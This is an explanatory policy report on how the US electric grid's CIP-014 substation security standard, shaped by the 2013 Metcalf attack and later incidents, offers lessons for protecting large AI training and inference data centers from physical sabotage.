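# Protecting frontier AI facilities from physical sabotage: lessons from electric grid security rules

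## Substations, AI data centers and what each depends on

Physical sabotage is deliberate damage to equipment, buildings or supply lines by outsiders, insiders or armed forces. It has become a concern in AI because companies train and run the most capable models at a small number of very large data centers. These frontier AI sites draw as much electricity as a city. To keep working, they need power, cooling and network links, all of which depend on equipment that people can damage.

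The United States has faced a similar problem with its electric grid, which relies heavily on a limited number of large substations. After the 2013 rifle attack on the Metcalf substation in California, federal regulators required owners to protect the most important substations under a standard called CIP-014. The standard had gaps, and regulators approved a rewritten version in September 2026. Strikes hit data centers in the Gulf that same year. How much of the grid's experience applies to AI data centers depends on what breaks in each case and how long it stays broken.

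### What a substation does

Power plants tend to be far from the people who use their electricity, and wires lose energy as heat. The loss grows with the square of the current. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to carry the same power, so the line loses only a quarter as much energy. Grid companies therefore raise the voltage to send power long distances and lower it again near the customer. They do this at substations, which contain transformers to change the voltage, and switches and circuit breakers to route the power and cut off faulty lines.

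A transformer has two copper windings around a steel core. Alternating current in one winding induces a voltage in the other, and the ratio of turns sets the ratio of voltages. Large transformers are hard to obtain. Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026) describes units the size of a two-story house, weighing up to 400 tons, each engineered for its destination. Johns Hopkins engineers Yao and Dvorkin (2026) report in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* that units differ in features such as voltage class, cooling, controls and the engineering rules that apply at the site. Skilled workers wind the coils by hand, and the core needs a special grade of steel that only one US mill makes. Large units cost too much and differ too much for utilities to store them as spares in meaningful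 numbers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Unnoticed Component That Could Cripple America’s Grid*.

Published waiting times for a new transformer differ, mostly because they measure different things. *Mind the gap*, by Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske, puts the average US wait in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks for power transformers and 143 weeks for generator step-up units, which connect power plants to the transmission grid. In S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026), the head of Hitachi Energy, the world's biggest transformer maker, gave a wait of up to 40 months for large units. PwC analysts estimate up to four years, according to pv magazine (2026). Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives shorter waits, over 12 months for most power transformers and over 24 for the largest. Two to three years seems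 a fair estimate for a large unit ordered now, with some orders taking longer.

Lead times used to be shorter, though perhaps not by as much as people say. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, reports that they have quadrupled in four years from about six months. The six-month figure probably includes smaller units. The National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012), written in 2007, already put manufacture alone at as much as 12 to 16 months, plus several more for transport, installation and testing.

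In an emergency, some buyers would get transformers ahead of others already waiting. Dvorkin, whom Tuddenham quotes, said that "transformers will first be delivered to whoever can pay the highest premium", referring to utilities bidding against data centers. An AI company that lost a transformer would be better able to replace it than a small-town utility.

### Losing one element and losing several

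Storms bring down lines and pole-mounted transformers every year, and crews usually restore power within days or weeks. HSToday's *Interdependency*, an article on the security problems that utilities and data centers share, points out that utilities' experience with such losses mostly involves equipment that is easy to replace.

For the bigger elements, grid planners rely on a rule called N-1, which says that whenever any one element fails, the rest must keep working within their limits. Suppose three lines feed a city that needs 900 megawatts (MW), and each line can safely carry 500 MW. Normally each carries 300 MW. If one fails, the other two immediately carry 450 MW each, and the city keeps its power. If two fail together, the last line would have to carry all 900 MW, so its protective equipment disconnects it before it burns, and the city loses power.

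A real network usually has other paths for the displaced power, but the neighboring lines that carry it may already be close to their limits. If those lines disconnect, their load shifts to others. Operators have little time to intervene, because generation has to match demand from moment to moment and the grid can store only a small part of what it carries. In August 2003, a few line failures in Ohio spread this way and cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

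The grid can lose most substations one at a time, but it may not withstand losing one of the few whose failure could start a cascade, or an attack on several places at once. The National Research Council reported that security planners generally agreed key high-voltage substations were the most worrying targets in the transmission system. Nobody can guard thousands of miles of line, but crews can rebuild a line about as fast as the replacement towers arrive. The council added that virtually no utility had the staff or equipment to deal with several attacks on major components at once.

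The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) is the US agency that regulates interstate electricity transmission and wholesale power sales. It approves reliability standards for the bulk power system (the high-voltage generation and transmission network, excluding local distribution) and can order new ones. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit that grew out of a voluntary council of utilities founded in 1968, writes and enforces the standards under FERC's oversight. They became mandatory after Congress changed the law in 2005.

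Both were set up to deal with the companies that make and move electricity. A data center has traditionally been just a customer.

### Inside a frontier AI site

Some of these customers can now draw more power than San Diego, which averages about 800 MW. In November 2026 the largest was the New Carlisle site of Anthropic and Amazon, at about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 followed at about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at about 824 MW. Epoch AI, a research group, bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements. It expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The data center figures cover only computing hardware, and cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 40 percent at peak.

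By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest single AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

Most of the power goes into chips, hundreds of thousands of them at a large site, and nearly all of it becomes heat. Liquid carries the heat to cooling equipment outside. If the cooling stops, the chips have to slow down or switch off, even when the site still has power.

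Electricity arrives at high voltage, often through a substation that serves only that site. Yao and Dvorkin count dedicated transformers and uninterruptible power supplies among the equipment that data centers rely on. An uninterruptible power supply is essentially a bank of batteries with electronics that keep the current steady. It supplies power during an outage until backup generators take over. At this scale, full backup amounts to building a second power plant, so an operator may back up only the most important loads. Some sites generate their own power from gas, which makes them less dependent on the grid but dependent on gas supply and turbines. Turbines, like transformers, can take two to five years to arrive, according to HSToday.

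An AI data center depends on very fast internal links that let its chips work as one machine, and on fiber-optic lines that connect the site to its users and to other data centers. It also depends on technicians who replace failed parts, operators who monitor the power and cooling plant, guards, and many contractors. Several of the largest sites are still well short of their planned size, so construction continues next to halls that are already running.

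Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is less than the average wait for a power transformer in 2025. Developers presumably manage this by ordering the electrical equipment long before they break ground, but that doesn't help an operator who loses a transformer without warning.

Grid stability also depends on data centers. They disconnect to protect their hardware when the incoming voltage is abnormal, and HSToday notes that this can destabilize the grid. If a gigawatt of demand suddenly disappears, the power plants supplying it are left producing more than the grid needs.

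### Training campuses and inference fleets

A training campus is a site, or a few linked sites, whose chips work together for weeks or months to train one model. Each chip handles part of the data or part of the model, and at every step the chips must exchange results before any of them can continue. If some of the equipment fails, the training run generally stops.

With so many parts, something fails often enough without any attacker, so developers save checkpoints, which are full copies of the model as it stands, together with whatever the training software needs to resume. If a ninety-day run saves a checkpoint every hour, a power cut on day sixty loses at most an hour of computing, plus the time to restart. If somebody wrecks the site's transformers on day sixty, the last checkpoint still holds nearly sixty days of work, but the remaining thirty days have to wait for new transformers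 or for another campus of similar size. There are few such campuses, and their owners are using them. The developer loses all sixty days only if every copy of the checkpoint was in a building that burned. Keeping a copy elsewhere prevents this at little expense, although each extra copy gives thieves another opportunity to steal the model.

An inference fleet is the set of data centers that run finished models for users, usually spread over many places. Each question uses only a small part of one site, and any site with a copy of the model can answer it. When one site goes down, software can send its traffic to the others, as far as their spare capacity allows. The arithmetic is the same as for the three power lines. Ten equal sites running at 85 percent of capacity can lose one, because the other nine then run at about 94 percent, but if they lose two, they have to turn some users away.

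Traffic also moves to another data center only if someone has arranged for that in advance. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* describes how an accidental fault at an Amazon Web Services data center in northern Virginia disrupted banking, logistics and government operations in October 2025, even though Amazon runs data centers in many other regions.

A campus and a fleet differ in how they are used, but often not in their buildings. Epoch AI cautions that a large site can run many workloads in parallel or serve several users, and developers may use the same chips for training one month and inference the next. But larger single sites make it easier to train more capable models, so developers have a lasting reason to concentrate chips for training. They have more freedom to spread out chips for inference.

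### Attackers and kinds of harm

Whether protection is adequate depends on whom it has to stop. A lone attacker acts on a grievance or an ideology, with whatever tools he can buy. An organized group can divide the work and strike several places at once, which matters a great deal because a network that tolerates single losses may not tolerate several together. Attacks on power grids are an old problem outside the United States. The National Research Council cites figures showing that attackers hit or tried to hit 528 substations and 2,539 transmission towers worldwide between 1996 and 2006. In Colombia, they struck the grid more than 100 times a year.

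State proxies and insiders can be grouped together because both have advantages that a fence does little to counter. A proxy may have a government's money and intelligence, and an insider already has a badge. The council warned that insiders, willing or coerced, could considerably amplify any attack. The last group is armed forces, whose missiles and drones nobody expects a private company to stop alone. S&P Global mentions in passing that the war in Ukraine has reportedly destroyed 7,000 transformers. Even years after an attack, it can be hard to tell which kind of attacker was responsible, as with the Metcalf shooters, who remain unidentified.

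Physical attacks can interrupt work, destroy equipment or cause data loss. An interruption stops work but leaves the equipment intact. It immediately affects an inference fleet with no spare capacity, along with its users, whereas a training campus with recent checkpoints can go an hour without power without losing much work. Destroyed equipment makes physical attacks slow to recover from. HSToday argues that cyberattacks, though damaging, may be quicker to repair, because the owner of a wrecked transformer has to join a queue for replacements that is already years long. For a training campus, that delay could easily exceed the length of the run that the attack interrupted.

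Discussions of substations rarely mention data loss. But an AI site could lose checkpoints, finished models or research records, and buying new hardware would not restore them.

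## The Metcalf attack and the first mandatory standard, 2013 to 2015

The US government had reason to worry about substations before the Metcalf attack. The National Research Council finished a study of terrorism and the power grid in 2007, but the government kept it classified until late 2012. The Council ranked key substations as the most worrying targets and warned that recovery from a coordinated attack on several sites could take many months, or several years in the worst case. Much of the country's capacity to build the largest equipment had moved abroad over the previous thirty years. High-voltage transformers make up less than 3 percent of US transformers but carry 60 to 70 percent of the electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid* (2015).

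Owners had little obligation to act on the warning. NERC published voluntary guidelines on substation security, ran exercises and sent out alerts. Two of its mandatory standards touched on physical security, as NERC (2014) later told FERC. One required companies to report damage and threats, and the other required them to control physical access to certain computer systems. Neither required owners to protect transformers from attack. Before 2014, owners' security work aimed mainly at vandals and copper thieves, according to a passage by Paul Parfomak of the Congressional Research Service in *Utility Attacks* (2014), an article from ASIS, an association of security managers. This was understandable, since theft was a regular expense and planned attacks on large substations mostly happened in other countries.

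### The attack and the alarm it caused

Just before 1 a.m. on April 16, 2013, somebody cut telephone cables near Pacific Gas and Electric's Metcalf substation, outside San Jose. About half an hour later, gunmen shot at the substation for nearly 20 minutes. They hit 17 transformers and did more than $15 million in damage. Officers arrived just after the shooting stopped, found a locked fence and nothing suspicious, and left. A company worker came to survey the damage nearly an hour and a half later.

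Few customers, if any, lost power, because grid operators routed electricity around the damaged site and drew on power plants in Silicon Valley. NERC told FERC that no customers lost service. Other accounts mention brief outages in nearby neighborhoods, though large users apparently noticed nothing. Replacing the damaged parts took weeks, which is short compared with the wait for a new large transformer.

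Jon Wellinghoff, FERC's chairman at the time, said military experts had told him the attack looked like a professional job. He called it the most significant act of domestic terrorism against the grid so far. An FBI spokesman said the bureau did not think a terrorist organization was responsible, and in 2015 news reports said the Department of Homeland Security had found signs of an insider. Pacific Gas and Electric offered a $250,000 reward, but as of 2026 police have arrested no one. The cut cables suggest planning and perhaps some local knowledge, but they do not show the motive.

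Metcalf was a minor event by the measure regulators usually apply to grid failures, which is how many customers lose power and for how long. It alarmed them because a few people with rifles had disabled much of a major substation and escaped, and because the grid had held up under fairly easy conditions. Demand is low on an April night, and nearby power plants could make up the difference. Representative Henry Waxman, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, said that slightly different conditions could have caused serious outages. The Congressional Research Service, in *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* (2018), called the attack a turning point that led utilities across the country to rethink their security. Pacific Gas and Electric announced that it would spend $100 million over three years to protect its substations.

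### The analysis of nine substations

The grid had survived the loss of one substation, but FERC's staff had also modeled what would happen if attackers disabled several on the same day. In March 2014 the Wall Street Journal reported their finding that losing nine key substations together on a hot summer day could black out the country from coast to coast. The newspaper did not name the nine. The United States has about 55,000 transmission substations, according to ASIS's *The Power of Physical Security*.

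An Energy Department official who knew of the study told the newspaper that the grid was resilient and that attackers would find it difficult to disable so many sites. The official had a fair point about likelihood, since the scenario combined peak demand with nine nearly simultaneous, successful attacks by people who knew which substations to pick. Losing nine random substations would probably have caused local trouble at most. Outsiders also could not check the modeling, because FERC kept it secret. But the official's objection does not refute the main finding that a tiny share of substations matters far more than the rest. The 2003 blackout had already shown how far a few failures could spread.

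Cheryl LaFleur, FERC's acting chairman, called the disclosure irresponsible and said it gave attackers a roadmap. In April the Energy Department's inspector general concluded that FERC should have classified at least some of the material. A number alone is of limited use to an attacker, and the National Research Council had already discussed the grid's choke points publicly. The underlying list of sites would have been more useful, and secrecy became one of the main focuses of the rule that followed.

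FERC ordered that rule five days before the newspaper reported on the analysis, so the report did not prompt it. According to the law firm Van Ness Feldman, the background was a series of press interviews about Metcalf that Wellinghoff, by then out of office, gave in February 2014, followed by questions from Senators Wyden, Reid, Feinstein and Franken.

### Writing the rule in 90 days

On March 7, 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to produce a standard on physical security. No existing standard specifically required companies to protect the grid from physical attack, as FERC explained in *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014), the order that later approved the new one.

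Under the March order, owners would have to identify their critical facilities, evaluate the threats to them, and carry out a security plan. Outsiders would check the work. FERC set no minimum number of critical facilities and said it expected most substations to fall outside the rule.

NERC's normal procedure was too slow for the deadline, so its standards committee shortened the periods for comments and voting. NERC took comments on the scope of the project for one week in late March and held a technical conference on April 1. It published a draft on April 10 and gave people 15 days to comment. Companies that a standard will bind can vote on it, as can other interested parties. The draft won 82 percent approval in the first ballot and 86 percent in the final one. NERC's board adopted it on May 13, and NERC filed it with FERC on May 23, almost two weeks early.

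The drafters worked impressively fast for a process that needs broad consent from the industry. To move that quickly, they borrowed what they could from existing standards and left hard questions of method to the owners.

While FERC was considering the draft, the Congressional Research Service published the first edition of its report on transformer substations. The report suggested that Congress might consider whether voluntary measures, chosen by each company, were appropriate, according to Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Power Grid Vulnerable to Attack, Says CRS Report Suggesting More Oversight* (2014). FERC had largely settled that question in March, and the debate over the summer was about how much discretion a mandatory rule should leave to owners.

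### The word "widespread"

NERC's draft covered substations whose loss "could result in widespread instability, uncontrolled separation, or Cascading within an Interconnection." An interconnection is a large grid whose generators all run in step. It becomes unstable when voltage or frequency drifts out of control. Uncontrolled separation means that the grid splits apart in an unplanned way, and cascading means that one failure sets off others, as in the August 2003 blackout.

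FERC had used nearly the same phrase in March, but without "widespread." In July 2014 it proposed to approve the standard and have NERC remove the word. NERC had never defined it, and federal law's definition of reliable operation did not include it. An owner could interpret the word in a way that left important substations off the list, and an auditor would have trouble proving the owner wrong.

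The industry was divided. Pepco, a utility, supported FERC because it expected auditors to second-guess whatever an owner decided the word meant. Southern California Edison, the Tennessee Valley Authority and many others wanted to keep the word because they feared that the standard would otherwise grow to cover local outages that had no effect on the wider grid. Some of them added that everyone in the industry knew what it meant, but Kansas City Power & Light, which had taken part in the drafting, agreed that the term needed interpretation.

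FERC approved the standard, CIP-014-1, in Order No. 802 on November 20, 2014. FERC treated the disagreement as proof that the word was unclear, and told NERC to remove it or propose something better within six months of the order taking effect. NERC removed the word and filed the new text on May 15, 2015. FERC (2020) noted in a later order that nobody had contested the change.

The change probably mattered less than the argument implies. In the same order, FERC assured the industry that only instability with a "critical impact on the operation of the interconnection" would count. Owners still had to interpret that phrase and decide how much instability was too much, without a numerical threshold in the standard.

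FERC also gave up the power to add substations to an owner's list or remove them. Its March order had called for a procedure to do this, but NERC left it out of the draft, and FERC proposed in July to put it back. Most commenters opposed this. They questioned FERC's legal authority, asked how an owner could contest a decision while keeping the details secret, and wanted to know which other government bodies might get the same power. NERC argued that FERC could already penalize an owner whose study was plainly deficient and make it redo the study. FERC accepted this and said its staff would audit a representative number of companies.

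Auditing a sample is weaker than reviewing every list, because an auditor has to show that the owner's method was unsound, whereas a regulator with the original power could have added any substation it thought important. FERC said it would order changes to the standard if the audits found that owners were missing critical sites. The standard's replacement, CIP-014-4, won approval on September 10, 2026, according to the Troutman Energy Report.

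### Which substations an owner has to study

Under NERC's *CIP-014-1 Reliability Standard*, an owner identifies its critical substations through a simple screen followed by an engineering study.

Any substation that operates at 500 kilovolts (kV) or more passes the screen and goes on to the study. One that operates between 200 and 499 kV passes if it connects to at least three other stations at 200 kV or higher and its lines score more than 3,000 points in total. A line of 200 to 299 kV scores 700 points, and a line of 300 to 499 kV scores 1,300. Lines below 200 kV don't count.

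A substation with two 345 kV lines and one 230 kV line, each going to a different station, scores 1,300 + 1,300 + 700 = 3,300, so its owner has to study it. If both 345 kV lines went to the same station, the score would be the same, but the owner would not have to study the substation because it would connect to only two others. A substation with four 230 kV lines scores 2,800 and does not have to be studied either, but a fifth line would raise its score to 3,500. The points roughly represent how much power moves through a site. They have no unit, although ASIS gives the threshold in kilovolts.

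The standard also applies to substations that grid planners have already identified as important to operating limits that, if exceeded, could destabilize the grid. It applies to equipment essential to a nuclear plant's connection to the grid as well, but equipment inside the plant's protected area is exempt because nuclear regulators already oversee security there.

The drafters took these thresholds from an existing cybersecurity standard, which saved owners from sorting their substations twice. NERC acknowledged that the screen would include more substations than necessary, but said the drafters could not technically justify a higher threshold. Allan Wick, who served on the drafting committee, told ASIS that the standard would end up covering 200 or fewer substations belonging to roughly 30 companies. That is less than 0.4 percent of the 55,000.

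The standard exempts power plants because the grid normally has other generation to fall back on and planners already prepare for the loss of a plant. One advocacy group told FERC that losing a single plant could set off a cascade, but FERC found too little evidence to extend the rule. The standard also excludes backup control centers and control centers that can monitor the grid but not operate its equipment. FERC had more doubts about this exclusion and asked NERC to report within two years on whether the most important control centers needed more protection.

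The standard also excludes substations that matter only to the customers they serve. In the March order, FERC recognized that owners might want to protect facilities that supply especially important customers, but it limited the mandatory rule to facilities that could destabilize the grid. An outage confined to one county, like the one caused by gunfire in Moore County, North Carolina, in 2022, does not meet that test. The loss of a substation that feeds a single data center normally would not meet it either, however valuable the data center's work.

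### The six requirements

The standard numbers its requirements R1 to R6. They follow the order in which an owner does the work.

R1 requires a risk assessment, in which the owner models how losing each substation that met the screening criteria would affect the grid. This includes substations the owner plans to put into service within 24 months. NERC suggested removing all the lines at a single substation from the model and checking whether failures spread over a large area, but it let owners choose their own method because it considered regions and networks too different for a single one. An owner with at least one critical substation must repeat the assessment every 30 months, and an owner with none every 60. The owner must also identify the main control center that can operate each critical substation.

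The name "risk assessment" is a little misleading. The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that runs dams and power lines, pointed out that R1 measures the impact of losing a substation, not the likelihood of an attack. FERC saw no practical reason to rename it.

More importantly, the suggested study considers the loss of one substation at a time, while the analysis that caused such alarm in 2014 considered losing nine together. A substation could be harmless to lose alone but dangerous to lose along with two others, and a study of single losses would miss it. Losing 17 transformers at Metcalf on an April night did not destabilize the grid, so a study of those conditions would have left the substation off the list. A study of a summer afternoon might have included it.

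R2 requires a third party to verify the assessment within 90 days. The verifier can be a registered grid planner or anyone else with experience in transmission planning, but cannot belong to the owner's corporate group. It can recommend adding or removing substations. The owner then has 60 days to accept each recommendation or record a technical reason for refusing.

R3 covers cases in which one company owns a critical substation and another runs the control center that operates it. The owner must notify the operator within seven days of completing R2, because the operator now has a site to protect too.

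R4 requires owners and operators to evaluate the threats to each critical site. They have to consider what is distinctive about the site, past attacks on similar sites, and any warnings from law enforcement or intelligence. The example Wick gave ASIS was a substation in a small valley, which has different problems from one on open ground.

R5 requires the company to develop a security plan within 120 days of completing R2. The plan must contain measures to "deter, detect, delay, assess, communicate, and respond to" the threats the company found under R4. It must also include arrangements with law enforcement, a timetable for the improvements and a way to track new threats.

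R6 requires a third-party review of both the threat evaluation and the plan, within 90 days of the plan's completion. Reviewers can come from government, law enforcement or the military, or from a firm with experience of physical security in the electric industry and at least one certified specialist on the review staff. NERC can approve other reviewers. As with R2, the company has 60 days to adopt each recommendation or explain in writing why it won't.

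All the evidence stays at the company's own offices, where auditors can inspect it. This limits leaks and avoids creating a central list of critical substations that someone could steal.

### A plan, but no wall

These requirements do not oblige owners to build walls, hire guards or install cameras. An owner could comply with a chain-link fence and a good alarm if its evaluation and reviewer both supported that choice. FERC had invited this approach in March, when it wrote that no single response would suit every site.

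NERC argued that a measure that works at one substation may be useless at another, and that threats change faster than it can normally rewrite a standard, so a fixed list would soon be out of date. It also argued that a list might discourage owners from trying anything better, since they could satisfy an auditor by buying what was on it. Wick said the committee wanted as much flexibility as possible in reaching the same result. He told ASIS that, to delay an intruder, one owner might build a 20-foot wall topped with razor tape and another might use a chain-link fence.

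Flexibility also lets an owner spend money on recovery. NERC accepts spare equipment as a valid part of a plan, and also building a second substation that makes the first one less critical. FERC had argued in its July proposal that such measures might matter more than guarding the site, because no protection can stop every attack. Tucson Electric Power was adding spare parts so that it could replace a damaged transformer sooner. Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association, whose members sell security equipment, thought physical protection was more cost-effective, and he may be right about some sites.

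The case for flexibility is persuasive on the choice of equipment but weaker on how strong the protection has to be. NERC says that a plan must give an "adequate level of protection," but the standard never describes the attacker. Nuclear regulators do this with a design basis threat, which defines the attacker that a plant must be able to withstand. Without one, two owners with similar substations could prepare for very different attackers, one for a copper thief and the other for a team like the one at Metcalf, and each could honestly call its plan adequate.

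CIP-014 therefore depends heavily on outside reviewers. The owner chooses them and can reject their advice if it gives reasons. It can also have them work alongside its own staff from the start, which is efficient but means they check work they helped produce. NERC encouraged its auditors to rely on a review if the reviewer was qualified and independent and the scope was clear. Some utilities thought the review requirement went too far. The Northern Indiana Public Service Company objected that other reliability standards trusted owners to assess themselves. FERC replied that those standards gave owners firm criteria to apply, whereas CIP-014 had them devise their own analysis, so a second opinion was worth having. It also refused to treat a favorable review as proof of compliance.

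Owners who broke the rules could face penalties, contrary to an ASIS report that they faced none. Order No. 802 approved the severity ratings that NERC uses to set penalties under the standard, and FERC can enforce the standard independently.

Nobody had a good estimate of the cost. FERC estimated that the paperwork for a first security plan would cost about $19,500 per company. Trade associations replied that one medium-sized utility expected to pay contractors around $270,000 for the studies, verification and planning. They worried that state regulators would use FERC's low figure when deciding which costs a utility could pass on to its customers. Neither figure included the protection itself, which accounts for most of the spending, judging by Pacific Gas and Electric's $100 million. However, Parker said that utilities were finding it easier to justify rate increases for security after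 Metcalf.

The standard took effect in October 2015, when owners' first risk assessments were due. Owners then had up to 420 days to finish the remaining steps, until late November 2016, more than three and a half years after the attack. They could install the fences, sensors and spare transformers even later, on any timetable they had written into their plans and could defend to an auditor.

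## Attacks and enforcement under the first standard, 2015 to 2024

The best-known substation attack of these years hit two sites that CIP-014 did not cover. At about 7 p.m. on December 3, 2022, someone shot at a Duke Energy substation in Carthage, North Carolina. Gunfire later hit a second substation in West End, and most of Moore County lost power.

### Moore County

Early reports put the number of customers without power at 36,000 to 40,000. *Sector Spotlight*, a substation security guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives a power company's figure of about 45,000. A customer is usually a household or a business, so the number of people affected was larger.

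Local officials declared a state of emergency, imposed a nightly curfew and closed the schools for four days. The hospital and one town's water and sewer services ran on generators. Duke had repaired or replaced all the damaged equipment by December 7. An 87-year-old woman who needed an oxygen machine at night died during the outage, and in August 2023 the state medical examiner ruled her death a homicide. By then the police had arrested nobody, even with about two dozen shell casings as evidence and a $75,000 reward on offer.

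CIP-014 did not apply because the Moore County substations were distribution substations, which lower the voltage for local customers. The standard's screen starts at 200 kV, and Congress left local distribution to the states when it gave FERC authority over grid reliability. The surrounding grid kept running normally, so even a high-voltage substation would not have been covered if its loss had no greater effect.

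At Metcalf, operators had sent power around the damaged site. Rerouting is harder on local networks, which tend to branch outward from a substation, so customers at the end of a branch may have no other supply. A rule designed to prevent cascading outages therefore leaves out many of the places where an attack would most directly hurt people.

### Washington, Baltimore and Nashville

Attacks on several substations in the Pacific Northwest in November 2022 also damaged equipment and caused outages, according to CISA. On Christmas Day that year, two men broke into four substations near Tacoma, Washington, and cut power to thousands of customers. Both pleaded guilty. They wanted to cause an outage so they could burgle a business, which suggests that disabling a small substation takes little planning or ideology.

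In February 2023 federal prosecutors charged two people, one of them the founder of a neo-Nazi group, with conspiring to attack substations around Baltimore. The other pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced her to 18 years in prison in September 2024. A jury convicted the founder in 2025, and he received 20 years. In November 2024 the FBI arrested a Tennessee man whom prosecutors accused of preparing to fly a drone carrying explosives into a Nashville substation.

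An informant had exposed the Baltimore plot, and undercover FBI employees had been in contact with the Nashville suspect for months, so neither case tested a substation's defenses. But the Nashville case involved a drone, which many of those defenses would not have stopped. CISA notes that drones can easily bypass traditional security measures.

### Counting the incidents

Physical incidents increased in 2022, but the size of the increase depends heavily on which incidents are counted. Companies reported almost 1,700 physical security incidents that year to the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which NERC runs. That was 10.5 percent more than in 2021, according to *NERC Files Report on Effectiveness on CIP-014 Physical Security Standard*. Typical incidents included vandalism, tampering, arson and gunfire. *Registered Entities Expect a Significant Increase in NERC's Focus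 on Physical Security* (2023), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives a figure of just over 100 attacks and suspicious activities at substations in roughly the same period.

NERC also tracks incidents that cause a measurable outage. These rose 71 percent from 2021 to 2022, a figure Hale (2023) cites in an S&P Global report on a grid security conference. Much of that increase reflects an unusually quiet 2021, since the 2022 total was only 20 percent above the 2020 level. If there were 100 such incidents in 2020, there were about 70 in 2021 and 120 in 2022.

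Companies must report serious disturbances to the Energy Department on Form OE-417. The Secure-the-Grid Coalition, which campaigns for stricter rules, has compiled these reports. Its *Loopholes in Grid Physical Security Identified* counts 245 physical attacks from October 2015, when CIP-014 took effect, to December 2019, or about 1.1 a week. Its *Motion to Intervene* (2023) gives a rate of nearly 1.5 a week, and the coalition argues that attacks are becoming more frequent.

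The coalition's other figures complicate that claim. Secure-the-Grid Coalition's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2023) gives a total of at least 919 from January 2010 to August 2022, or about 1.4 a week. That average is higher than the rate for 2015 to 2019 and close to the supposedly record rate of 2023. Attacks seem to have declined around the middle of the decade and then risen again. The totals also include ordinary crime and theft, so they are a poor measure of how many people were trying to bring down the grid.

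Better reporting could explain some of the increase, and perhaps all of the 10.5 percent. After Metcalf, and even more after Moore County, a worker who found a bullet hole had more reason to report it as an attack instead of blaming a careless hunter. New cameras and sensors also reveal intrusions that owners would once have missed. Reporting habits are a weaker explanation for the rise in incidents that caused outages, because a company has to find out why its customers lost power. But there are far fewer of these incidents, so a few bad weeks like those at the end of 2022 can noticeably change the annual total. The evidence supports a real increase in 2022, but not a steady rise since the standard took effect.

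### From self-assessment to penalty

NERC leaves most of the enforcement to six regional bodies. Under CIP-014, the process starts with the owner assessing its own substations. A regional body can ask the owner to certify that it has complied. The regional body for the upper Midwest did this in early 2016, with a worksheet covering the first three requirements. Owners are also supposed to report their own violations.

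Regional auditors then check the work, though at first they did so rather lightly. Under their original worksheet for CIP-014, they were to presume that they could rely on the third-party reviews, according to *CIP-014 Update* (2022), written by a consultant at the regional body ReliabilityFirst. The reviewer the owner had chosen was therefore probably the main check on the owner's list and plan in many cases.

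A more demanding guide for auditors came out in November 2021, seven years after FERC approved the standard, but it covers only the risk assessment. Auditors first check whether the owner studied the right substations. They then examine the computer model of the grid, including how much demand it assumes. Finally, they check whether the owner properly tested for instability, uncontrolled separation and cascading. In mid-2022 the old worksheet was still being revised so that auditors could use the guide.

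When auditors find a violation, the regional body notifies the company and assesses how much risk the violation posed to the grid. The company has to fix the problem and can contest the finding or negotiate a settlement. Regional bodies can close minor cases without a penalty. For more serious ones, NERC files a notice of penalty with FERC, and the penalty takes effect unless FERC decides within 30 days to review it.

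### The violations on record

The published enforcement record for CIP-014 is very small. Michael Mabee, a private critic of grid regulation who maintains a database of violations, told FERC in comments filed in January 2020 that there had been only four citations since the Metcalf attack, all of them administrative (Mabee 2020). His earlier article, *Electric Grid Cyber Cover-Up*, had found just one.

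White & Case's *NP18-14-000*, a law firm's summary, gives details of two cases, at least one of which was more serious than "administrative" suggests. Auditors in the western region found that a company's security plans had no specific measures against many of the threats the company had identified. At one critical facility, the plan had nothing to counter a top threat. The violation lasted from June 2016 to January 2020. Its case number dates from 2017, so the company apparently needed more than two years to correct the plans after the auditors noticed. The regional body rated the risk moderate, partly because the company had other controls, and the penalty was $0.

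In the other case, a group of companies left a substation out of their risk assessment because they misapplied the criteria. They reported the mistake themselves after about ten months of noncompliance. The settlement covered this and 126 other violations of the physical and cybersecurity standards, with a total penalty of $10 million, or about $79,000 per violation. E&E News' *Grid regulator hits utility with record $10M fine* reported in early 2019 that it was the largest fine of its kind to date. Because the settlement covered so many violations, it gives almost no indication of how large a penalty regulators thought the missing substation deserved.

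NERC did not name the companies, but SecurityWeek noted that news reports had identified the recipient of the fine as Duke Energy. Duke also owned the substations attacked in Moore County, but the standards did not apply to those sites, so there is no reason to connect the fine with that attack.

Some people in the industry thought enforcement had generally been too lenient. Patrick Miller, a consultant quoted in E&E News' *Twin $1M fines add to record year for grid enforcement*, said FERC audits and even congressional testimony had criticized NERC for being too lax. Penalties for security violations did rise in 2019, though mainly for cybersecurity. FERC also leads some audits itself, with NERC and regional staff, and reported in 2023 that most of the cybersecurity measures it examined met the requirements. That result is reassuring, but it provides little evidence about physical security.

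Outsiders cannot extend Mabee's count to 2024 because NERC no longer publishes its notices of penalty. Until 2020 it posted them with the companies' names and technical details redacted. In October 2019 several utility associations argued that even the redacted notices could help attackers. FERC and NERC staff agreed, and NERC stopped posting them, as Utility Dive reported. According to *COVERUP UPDATE* (Mabee, 2022), by the end of January 2022 FERC had released the names of 141 violators in response to Mabee's requests and withheld 1,349. Those figures cover all the critical infrastructure standards since 2010, not just CIP-014. Mabee has sued FERC for the remaining names.

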